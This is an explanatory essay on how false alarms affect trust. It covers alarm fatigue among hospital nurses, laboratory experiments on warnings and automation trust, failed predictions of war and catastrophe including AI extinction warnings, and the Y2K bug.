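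A nurse who is busy with another patient would produce the same pattern. She can't refasten a loose sensor in a room she isn't visiting, so her absence causes more alarms there, not the other way round. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and they name both as possible explanations. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four said this made them respond faster.

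Bonafide's team then ran a larger study that adjusted for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable effect on response time, though the study could have missed a small one. It is still better evidence than the first study, and it suggests that much of the original association came from something other than recent needless alarms.

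### Deaths and the 2013 alert

In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose quickly and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued the alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) after receiving reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. In 36 of the events, somebody had inappropriately turned an alarm off. In 30, the alarm system was absent or inadequate; in 25, staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere; and in 21, the settings were wrong. Some events had more than one of these causes.

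The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about how common they are. Several of the listed causes, such as alarms that don't reach the nurse, also have nothing to do with false alarms.

The alert recommended that hospitals set guidelines for alarm limits, adjust the limits to individual patients and train staff. ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) explains that the Joint Commission then made alarm management a national safety goal for 2014, with compulsory requirements in two phases. In the first phase, hospitals had to identify which alarm signals most needed attention. Further requirements took effect in 2016.

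### Judgement or fatigue

If nurses are slow because they judge most alarms unimportant, they should still hurry to the alarms that are more likely to matter. If interruptions have worn them out, a run of alarms should slow their response to the next one, even when it is serious. The larger video study mostly supports the first explanation. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if earlier alarms had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes if those alarms had not.

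Nurses also took 11.7 minutes to respond when a child's family was in the room and 6.3 minutes when it wasn't, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. Healio quotes the researchers' theory that nurses quickly and intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. In laboratory experiments, people similarly respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right.

Some of these differences have other explanations. A nurse might run to a lethal-rhythm alarm that she thinks is probably false, because the loss would be so great if it were true. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8, which could mean that the experienced ones had learned how rarely alarms matter or that years of noise had dulled them. Workload matters too. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes and those with more than two took 10.6. A nurse in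 the second group may believe the alarm just as much but be holding another child's breathing tube. (Children with a nurse to themselves are probably sicker as well, so their alarms deserve more credence.)

Evidence from emergency departments also suggests that alarm noise has a small effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and minor ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the confirmation time for severe alarms, and an extra 4.8 an hour added one second for minor alarms. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship is linear, removing all that noise would save about one second on a severe alarm and 25 on a minor one. The effect on care could be larger, because examining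 a patient is harder than confirming an alarm.

The clearest signs of alarm fatigue come from individual disasters. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a well-known hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. If the staff never noticed the alarms, they can't have judged them unimportant, but after a death it is hard to tell whether they didn't notice or forgot.

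Switching alarms off is harder to classify, since people do it both because they distrust an alarm and because they can't stand the noise. Whatever the reason, it is more dangerous than discounting alarms, because a nurse who discounts them can still respond to an unusual one. In a case described by AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, staff had silenced all the heart alarms of a patient recovering from a heart attack. A nurse found him cold and without a pulse when she came to take his morning readings.

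Most alarms mean nothing, but it doesn't follow that nurses should ignore them. With 50 actionable alarms in 11,745, a nurse who responded to every alarm would make about 235 trips for each actionable one. If a trip takes a minute, that is about four hours of work. Saving a child's life would easily justify four hours, but many actionable alarms call for something much smaller, and the time has to come from other patients. The cost in the cost-loss rule therefore changes from minute to minute with the needs of other patients, so a nurse could be right to respond to one alarm and right to wait on another five minutes later, even if her beliefs about the alarms hadn't changed.

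### Trials of quieter monitors

Recent trials have greatly reduced the number of alarms, but few measured whether nurses then responded faster. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) programmed monitors in two children's units to wait before sounding and to sound only under certain conditions (*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*). Alarms per patient fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in a heart unit. The reduction lasted two years, with no increase in emergencies. Nurses said in surveys that they were better able to respond, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than measured response times.

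Even after a reduction this large, most alarms need no action. Suppose that 1% of a ward's alarms are actionable and a filter removes 80% of all alarms without losing any of the actionable ones. The actionable share rises to 5%, so a nurse should take each alarm about five times as seriously, but 19 in 20 will still be needless. If nobody tells her about the filter and she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the alarms have improved, she will need to see about 70 alarms, on average, to become 95% sure that they have. Until then, she may go on trusting them as little as she did before.

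Tests can also overstate how well filtering software works. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs*, tested a Korean monitor on 17 patients, improved its software for detecting electrical noise, and tested it again on 11 others. Its false alarm ratio fell from 72% to 28%. But the ratio for a second monitor, attached to the same patients for comparison, also fell from 30% to 16%, although the researchers don't describe any change to its software. Some of the first monitor's improvement probably came from testing it on different patients.

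Nurses' ratings of their workload fell by about half between the two trials, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the better software. Yet in the first trial, nurses rated the two monitors about equally, even though one had more than twice the false alarm ratio of the other. The drop in ratings may therefore have had little to do with false alarms. The trials recorded only events that set off an alarm, so they can't show whether the new software missed any emergencies.

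Much of this research reports fewer alarms without showing how many real problems the systems still caught. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a 2024 review, criticises two filtering studies for this. The main result of *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, a 2026 study, was that filters cut alerts from 74 to 5 per patient per day. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, a simulation from the same year, does report a detection rate. Its best filter reduced false alarms by 38% and caught 85% of events, but the simulation didn't include how staff would respond.

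One study did find that nurses responded faster, with hardly any reduction in noise. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) placed a laminated card under each monitor in an Istanbul intensive care unit, reminding nurses to check the settings and recognise the types of alarm. After 15 days, response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms and from 36 to 30 seconds for medium-priority ones. Repeated alarms fell by only 8–10%, and little changed in three comparison units.

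This suggests that nurses can respond faster without much improvement in the alarms. But the researchers didn't assign units at random, senior nurses gave occasional reminders, and everyone knew about the observation. Fifteen days is also too short to tell whether nurses will still notice the card after a year, when it may be as familiar as the alarms.

### Hospital alarms and public warnings

Patient monitors and tornado sirens both have high false alarm ratios, but a nurse can judge how many alarms are false much more easily than a resident can judge tornado warnings. She hears dozens of alarms in a shift and usually finds out within minutes whether each one mattered. Residents of the American Southeast get a tornado warning every year or so and often never learn what happened, and they greatly underestimate how many warnings are false.

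A nurse can also check an alarm herself by looking at the child through a window. If the child is pink and playing, it no longer matters much how often the alarm has been wrong. Someone under a tornado warning can't safely go outside to check, so he has to rely on the forecasters and their record.

She can also use each child's own alarm record. Twenty false alarms from one restless child are strong evidence that the next alarm from that child is false, because the same loose sensor probably causes them all, but they are almost no evidence about the child next door. In the worked example's terms, c is close to 1 within a room and much lower between rooms, even though the monitors are identical. The danger is that a child with a loose sensor can still get worse.

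Findings about fatigue from interruption don't easily apply to public warnings, because a siren that sounds once a year is too rare to wear people down by disrupting their sleep or concentration. If people respond less to the third hurricane warning in a decade, the cause must be something else, such as lower trust, the memory of evacuation traffic, or a belief that their own house is safe. We can't estimate the size of those effects from studies of nurses who hear an alarm every few minutes.

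## Laboratory experiments on trust after false alarms

Laboratory experiments mostly find a cry-wolf effect, but a fairly small one. In the laboratory, researchers decide how many alarms are false and who hears them. This avoids a problem with field studies, where nurses who hear more false alarms may also be busier, and counties with more false tornado alarms may have worse radar. Some experiments also find that distrust spreads from a faulty device to an accurate one, which is the closest laboratory evidence on how people treat a new warning after somebody else's failures.

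Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. Every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. People had good reason to fear the next shock less after a cancelled one, because the experimenter who gave the warning also decided whether to deliver the shock. A weather forecaster doesn't control hurricanes, so a storm that veers out to sea is much weaker evidence about whether her next warning is serious.

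### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton varied the share of alarms that were true and found that many participants responded to about that share of alarms. If a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they would respond to about a quarter of all alarms. Psychologists call this probability matching. Other participants responded to every alarm or to none.

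Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they tend to be true, is usually a mistake. Suppose a nurse hears 100 alarms, of which 25 are true, and can't tell them apart. Answering an alarm takes one minute, and missing a true one causes ten minutes of extra work. If she answers all of them, she spends 100 minutes. If she answers none, she spends 250. If she answers 25 at random, she misses an average of 18.75 true ones and spends an average of 212.5 minutes.

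Now suppose that a missed alarm causes only two minutes of extra work. Answering everything still takes 100 minutes and answering nothing takes 50, while matching takes about 62. In general, if p is the share of alarms that are true,

cost of matching = p × cost of always answering + (1 − p) × cost of never answering

The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from always answering and never answering, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. It is worst for alarms that are rarely true but warn of something terrible, because when few alarms are true, nearly all the weight falls on never answering.

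People who match their response rate to the alarm's accuracy have learned that accuracy quite well but make a mistake in how they act on it. Matching can be sensible if some alarms are more believable than others, since a nurse who can pick out the most worrying quarter of alarms will do much better than one who picks a quarter at random.

### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether false alarms make people ignore good advice. It analysed the decisions of 354 psychology students, who each played the manager of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%.

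Most students also got advice from a computer aid. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms by changing how likely frost had to be before the aid recommended salt. They scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather didn't affect the scores. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the advice no more often than expected by chance, based on the choices of a group that never saw it.

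| Chance of frost needed for advice to salt | False alarms / recommendations | False alarm ratio | Frosts missed (of 18) | Trust (1–6) | Compliance | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38/56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 29/45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 18/30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 8/15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

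Students with the 68% aid trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions than students with the 64% aid. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. Cutting false alarms further brought little benefit. With the 40% threshold, the aid missed most of the frosts and had no more influence than chance.

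Some of the loss of trust was justified. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added 11 recommendations, of which nine were false alarms. Following all 11 would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties. But a student who followed every recommendation from the 68% aid would have had an expected cost of about $960 a night, almost $100 less than the average for students with that aid.

The fall in trust is also odd, because students were rating the temperature forecasts, which were the same in every group. The aid's false alarms seem to have lowered trust in those forecasts, although students may have rated everything on the screen together.

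Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. With the 20% threshold, adding the probability lowered the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Raising the threshold to 30% without giving a probability lowered it only to $1,033, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who were given the probability could choose their own thresholds.

Showing people a probability can make them less likely to act when the chance is low but high enough to justify acting. In an earlier version of the task, in which salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%, students who saw a probability of 17–23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They may have thought a figure like 20% was too small to bother with. In another version, LeClerc explained the cost-loss arithmetic behind the aid's advice, but this didn't increase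 trust in it.

### Paying for protection against extreme seasons

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger experiment with 2,000 adult British residents, recruited online from the general population. Each participant went through ten imaginary seasons. In each season, they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection.

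For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, with false alarms in 13% of seasons, and another received forecasts that overstated the risk, with false alarms in 48%. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast without being told it was accurate. Among those who received a warning, the first group offered 330 points on average and the second offered 305. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

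The 25-point gap between the groups was also much smaller than the record justified. An extreme season had followed about 75% of warnings in the accurate group and 42% in the false alarm group. Someone who believed those percentages and neither liked nor disliked risk would pay about 370 points for protection in the first group and 210 in the second, a gap of about 160 points. Nine seasons contain only seven or eight warnings, so a careful person wouldn't have changed her estimate by the full amount, but even half of it would have meant a gap of about 80 points, so these participants discounted the warning too little.

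False alarms in the first three seasons lowered payments in the tenth season about as much as false alarms in seasons seven to nine did. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't regain lost trust. But participants knew that the same model produced all ten forecasts, so an early false alarm was as informative as a late one. They were therefore right to give early and late false alarms equal weight.

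The stated probability affected payments for protection more than the record of false alarms did. As the forecast probability rose, payments in the false alarm group increased about as steeply as those in the group with accurate forecasts. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, paid more for protection with or without a warning.

### Distrust that spreads to accurate devices

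When one cockpit alarm keeps going off for no reason, a pilot may still judge the others by their own records, which researchers call component-specific trust, or she may trust all of them less, which they call system-wide trust. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people flew a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid meant to detect failures. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to judge them together, trusting a perfect aid less when the other was unreliable.

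The faulty aid made up half of that system, so later experiments made it a smaller share. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges and found that distrust still spread to the other aids, even though information and feedback about the aids improved performance. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) found the same pattern with eight gauges, seven with perfect aids and one with an aid that was right 70% of the time. The faulty aid's false alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than its misses did.

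If people judged each aid by the average reliability of the group, one faulty aid would lower their trust in the others somewhat, but less as the number of aids grew. If one aid is perfect and another is 75% reliable, the average is 87.5%, so a person who judged both by the average would underrate the perfect one by 12.5 percentage points. With seven perfect aids and one that is 70% reliable, the average is about 96%, and the error is under four points. The average is a fair first guess when the aids look alike and nobody has had time to learn their separate records.

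If devices are independent and a person knows how reliable each one is, one device's false alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the next device and should not lower belief in its warnings. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, describes an experiment by Rice and Geels in which people received accurate, detailed information about each aid and still lowered their trust in the good ones.

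Distrust also spreads when people answer questionnaires about imaginary failures, but it is harder to say whether it should. Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. In most cases, trust in unrelated equipment such as the autopilot and landing gear fell almost as much as trust in the masks. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), 94 Americans read the same story and another 120 read about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Distrust spread to other devices in both studies.

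Winter and colleagues call this loss of trust partly illogical, but passengers have some reason for it, because the same mechanics may maintain both the masks and the landing gear, and poor maintenance could affect both. Suppose that one aircraft in 20 is badly maintained, and that both a false mask drop and a landing gear fault are ten times as likely on such an aircraft. After the masks drop, the chance that the aircraft is badly maintained rises from 5% to 34%, and a landing gear fault becomes nearly three times as likely. The absolute risk may still be tiny. If the pilot explained that someone had pressed the wrong button, the passengers would have much less reason to worry about the landing gear. Trust ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 can't show whether people lowered their trust by a reasonable amount.

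Emotion may also play a part. Rice and colleagues found that people who felt more negative about failing devices lost more trust in the unrelated ones, while age, income and education did not predict this loss. But participants reported their feelings after rating their trust, so some may have reported negative feelings because they had just decided not to trust the plane.

Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave 392 participants in the United States and India the story about the oxygen masks and asked how much they trusted other equipment and the people on the flight. They found signs that distrust spread to the people as well as the equipment. This is closer to the case of one forecaster being trusted less because of another's mistakes, but a flight crew and its equipment still belong to one airline.

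### Experiments in which distrust stayed put

Distrust of one faulty component doesn't always spread to the others. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in the faulty subsystem fell, but trust in the other two could stay high. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) point out in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that this was one of the few experiments to last several days. Most others gave people an hour or less. People may first judge a system as a whole, and judge its parts separately only when they know it better.

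Making the parts of a system look different doesn't always stop distrust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which participants worked with four drones. Distrust spread whether the drones looked alike or differed in colour, wing shape and size.

Lopez and colleagues tried different voices instead. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms. After a period without errors, the living room lights began to fail 40% of the time. For half the students, one voice assistant controlled all the rooms, and for the rest, each room had its own. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 100:

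| | Living room, before and after | Other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| Four voices | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room assistant, and the small drop for the other rooms was within chance. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, perhaps because they looked good next to the living room. Lopez and colleagues treat this as system-wide trust because one room's failures affected ratings of the others, but distrust didn't spread to the accurate devices in either group. The number of voices made no detectable difference to how much students used each device.

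Students could also set the lights themselves, and usually did. In the gauge experiments, people often had a second task. A person with spare attention can keep a separate record for each device, but this is difficult while flying a drone.

### Air traffic controllers

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect among real air traffic controllers. It examined 495 alerts that warned of two aircraft coming too close together. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded to them later.

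This was an analysis of radar records, not an experiment. A related paper by the same team, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives the number of centres as five, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the controllers' behaviour offers a good explanation for the result. They often saw the problem on their own screens and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they didn't have to rely on it.

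The finding may not extend to systems with a much higher share of false alerts. Nearly half of the alerts in the American data were false, so controllers still had good reason to pay attention. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false.

### Students and small stakes

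The students in the road-salting experiment were about 19 years old on average and could win a few dollars. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. People with little to lose may ignore an alarm out of boredom, which would exaggerate the cry-wolf effect. But obeying a false alarm on a screen takes little effort, while obeying a false hurricane warning can mean a night in traffic, so the experiment could also understate the effect. The British experiment makes it less likely that the effect is limited to students, though its participants had only £5 at stake.

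A bigger problem is that real disasters are rarer than the events in these experiments. Frost came on 18 of 60 nights in the road-salting task, and extreme seasons came about half the time in the British experiment, so participants saw plenty of warnings come true. Someone who lives below a dam may never see a warning come true, so the experiments could understate how much trust people lose in warnings of rare events.

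Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, had eight false alarms from its dam siren in four years. Nautilus reports that the first, in July 2020, filled the roads with people trying to leave. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody was joining him. One resident now says she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although the water could reach the town within an hour.

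Seattle's water utility, which runs the dam, replaced the warning system in October 2023. Residents then had to decide whether to trust the new system, a choice much like the one in the gauge experiments. Faults in the old equipment were a poor reason to distrust the new equipment, but the same utility ran both, and a work crew had accidentally set off the first false alarm. The new system gave a false alarm in March 2024.

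## Predictions of war and technological catastrophe that did not come true

The people of Carnation could judge their new siren by false alarms from the same dam. People who dismiss the warning that AI might wipe out humanity usually rely on the record of other people's warnings about other dangers, from poison gas to famine, which is less direct evidence.

### A century of forecast wars

Mueller, a political scientist, starts his list after the First World War, when a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In the next war, armies hardly used the chemical weapons that people had feared. Soon afterwards H. G. Wells announced that the end of all life was near, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee argued that wars were still getting worse. In 1979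 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that he did not believe anyone could prevent it. Ten years later the Cold War was ending with almost no fighting.

Others have made similar lists. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* recalls that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and that in the early 1970s some writers thought the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, resource depletion and global warming, but warming is still under way, so it is too early to call that warning false.

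These forecasters had different professions and feared different things, so they probably made separate mistakes, which supports Mueller's case. But their differences also make it harder to identify a flaw they all share with an AI researcher.

The best candidate explanation for these failed predictions is that people who extrapolate a danger tend to overlook how others will respond to it. Farmers grew more food, and Washington and Moscow took care not to fight each other directly. Mueller hints at this explanation when he endorses a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If AI researchers also underestimate how people will respond, the old failures are a reason to doubt their warnings.

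Some of these failures are weaker evidence against later warnings than they seem. The prime minister was wrong about gas and about the end of civilisation, but the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so his warning was closer to a near miss than to a false alarm. It is also hard to say when a warning has failed if it is like the one in Jonathan Schell's 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*, also on Mueller's list, which said that people would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons.

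Mueller has in mind the warning that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces the recent alarm to Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and to Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who put the chance above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Ball objects that journalists treated these people as authorities because they build the technology, and hardly asked where their claims came from.

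Suppose a listener would put the chance of extinction at 0.1% without the warning, and at 10% if he knew the forecaster was sound. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she is sound, his estimate is about 5%. In the harshest case from the earlier worked example, nine independent failures from her own population cut her chance of being sound to 9%, which lowers his estimate to about 1%. That is still ten times his estimate before he heard her. A listener who gave her only a 1% chance of being sound would be at 0.2% before counting any failures, so a listener's initial trust in the forecaster can matter more than Mueller's whole list.

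### Trains and electricity

Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024 that people had at some point considered everything "from trains to electricity" to be the end of the world.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate carriage. This was a false alarm about passengers' sanity, but it is hard to find anyone who expected railways to end the world.

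New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear electricity. In 1889 they watched a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, die on a wire that was supposed to carry a low voltage, and they demanded that the companies bury their cables. Thomas Edison exaggerated the danger of alternating current, but he was selling the rival system. This episode is weak evidence about how often warnings of extinction fail.

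A better example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because the warning about it was of extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, fearing it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and rejected it, whereas some of the most eminent AI researchers are themselves warning that AI could cause extinction.

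This reply works against Guo but not against Mueller. If we keep only the warnings from people with relevant expertise, the trains and the lawsuit come off the list, but Morgenthau and Toynbee stay on it.

### Warnings that fail before one succeeds

Kevin Roose, the journalist who moderated Guo's panel, said people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers this kind of argument with a story about a doctor. A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor warns him that it may not be safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

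If something is bound to happen at an unknown time, a sensible person will warn of it before she is certain it is about to happen, so most of her warnings will not come true. Alexander applies this to people who feared that Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon if America gave Ukraine more powerful arms. Suppose the risk is 2% for each new weapon under one theory and zero under another, and a listener thinks the two theories are equally likely. America then sends three new weapons without a nuclear response. The chance of that was 0.98³, or 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second, so the listener's belief in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

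Three safe steps should only slightly lower the listener's belief in the 2% theory. After 50 safe steps he should give it a 27% chance, and after 109 a 10% chance.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but in the drug story it rises with the dose. An invented version of the story has ten increasing doses. In the first case, the listener is sure that one of the ten is the lowest fatal dose and thinks each is equally likely to be it. In the second, he thinks there is a 50% chance that none of the ten is fatal, and divides the other 50% equally among them.

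| Safe doses so far | Sure that one is fatal: chance it is the next | Unsure: chance it is the next | Unsure: chance that any remaining dose is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% | 9% |

Each false alarm makes the next warning more believable if the danger is certain to arrive eventually. If the danger may never arrive, each false alarm makes the next warning only slightly more believable, and it lowers the chance that any warning will ever prove right. The effect of false alarms therefore depends almost entirely on whether the listener had good reason to be certain that the danger would arrive.

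Alexander accepts that his argument doesn't support his example of a pundit who predicts dictatorship at every election, because nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election until it becomes certain. By contrast, he thinks a drug must become toxic at some dose, an old man must eventually die, and AI must eventually become powerful.

The weak point is deciding which dangers belong on the second list. Morgenthau thought nuclear war did. He argued that the international system was too unstable to last, which implies that war had to come sooner or later. But people who predict catastrophe often think it is inevitable, so their confidence isn't enough to put a danger on the list. The evidence about a drug comes from toxicology, and the evidence that an old man will die comes from the billions of people who have already died. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether civilisations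 with advanced technology collapse.

The AI example also combines two claims, that AI will become dangerous and that it will cause extinction. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists, which is hard to dispute. But Hubinger warned of extinction, and a technology can be dangerous for a very long time without killing everyone, as nuclear weapons have been for 80 years. A listener can be certain that AI will become dangerous and still be in the "unsure" columns of the table about extinction.

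### How to score a 10% warning

Mueller complains that today's alarmists are more guarded than Morgenthau, who staked his reputation on predicting a war that never came. He writes that those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can announce that they were "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years.

Forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe within a decade at 10% would be mistaken to dismiss a safe decade, because it counts slightly against them. A rival who put the risk at 1% gave a safe decade a 99% chance, while they gave it 90%, so a safe decade multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by 1.1. Mueller is right that this hardly counts against them.

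A set of such warnings is much easier to test than a single one. The table shows what to conclude if a forecaster gives each of several separate events a 10% chance and none of them happens.

| Number of 10% warnings, all false alarms | Chance of this if 10% was right | Chance of this if 1% was right | Odds in favour of 1% multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |
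| 30 | 4% | 74% | 17 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 117 |

If some of the events do happen, the calculation uses the binomial formula. The probability that exactly k of n independent warnings come true, when each has probability p, is

n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each warning has probability p of coming true, the probability that k out of n do is largest when p equals k/n, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. Five out of 50 warnings coming true would be about 1,400 times as probable if p were 10% as if it were 1%.

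Another way to compare forecasters is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, one forecaster might give each of 100 events a 10% chance, and another might give each a 1% chance. If ten of the events happen, the first scores 0.090 and the second 0.098. If only one happens, the first scores 0.018 and the second 0.010.

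This only works if the warnings are separate. Someone who repeats every January that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 has given only one warning. Collecting 50 separate ten-year warnings about a single danger would take 500 years.

In practice we would have to score a forecaster on other questions, such as epidemics, recessions and new laws, and see whether about a tenth of the things she calls 10% likely happen. This test is imperfect because skill at predicting recessions may not carry over to predicting extinction. But someone who gives a 10% warning without any scored forecasts is asking us to trust her without a track record she could have tried to build.

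### The year 2000 bug

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. The best-known candidate is the Y2K bug. Early programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted blackouts and plane crashes. Governments and companies spent up to $500 billion on checks and repairs, and almost nothing went wrong when the date arrived.

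If a bank repaired its software and then had no failures at New Year 2000, that is almost no evidence about the Y2K warning, because we would expect the same result whether the bug was serious or trivial. Organisations that did little to prepare provide better evidence. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999 and that the country worked only on critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had no serious failures, and unprepared schools and small businesses had few problems.

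There was also evidence before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new dates early. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so by Gartner's ratio none should have been expected in 2000. Quiggin had made the sceptical case in print that year, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. He concludes that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

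Defenders of the repairs reply that those who didn't prepare benefited from everyone else's work. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software companies distributed their patches worldwide, and tests and code reviews had found faults that would have done much more damage. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the original warning that people had to check huge numbers of individual devices. If free patches were enough, he adds, Australia could have relied on them too and saved much of its A$12 billion.

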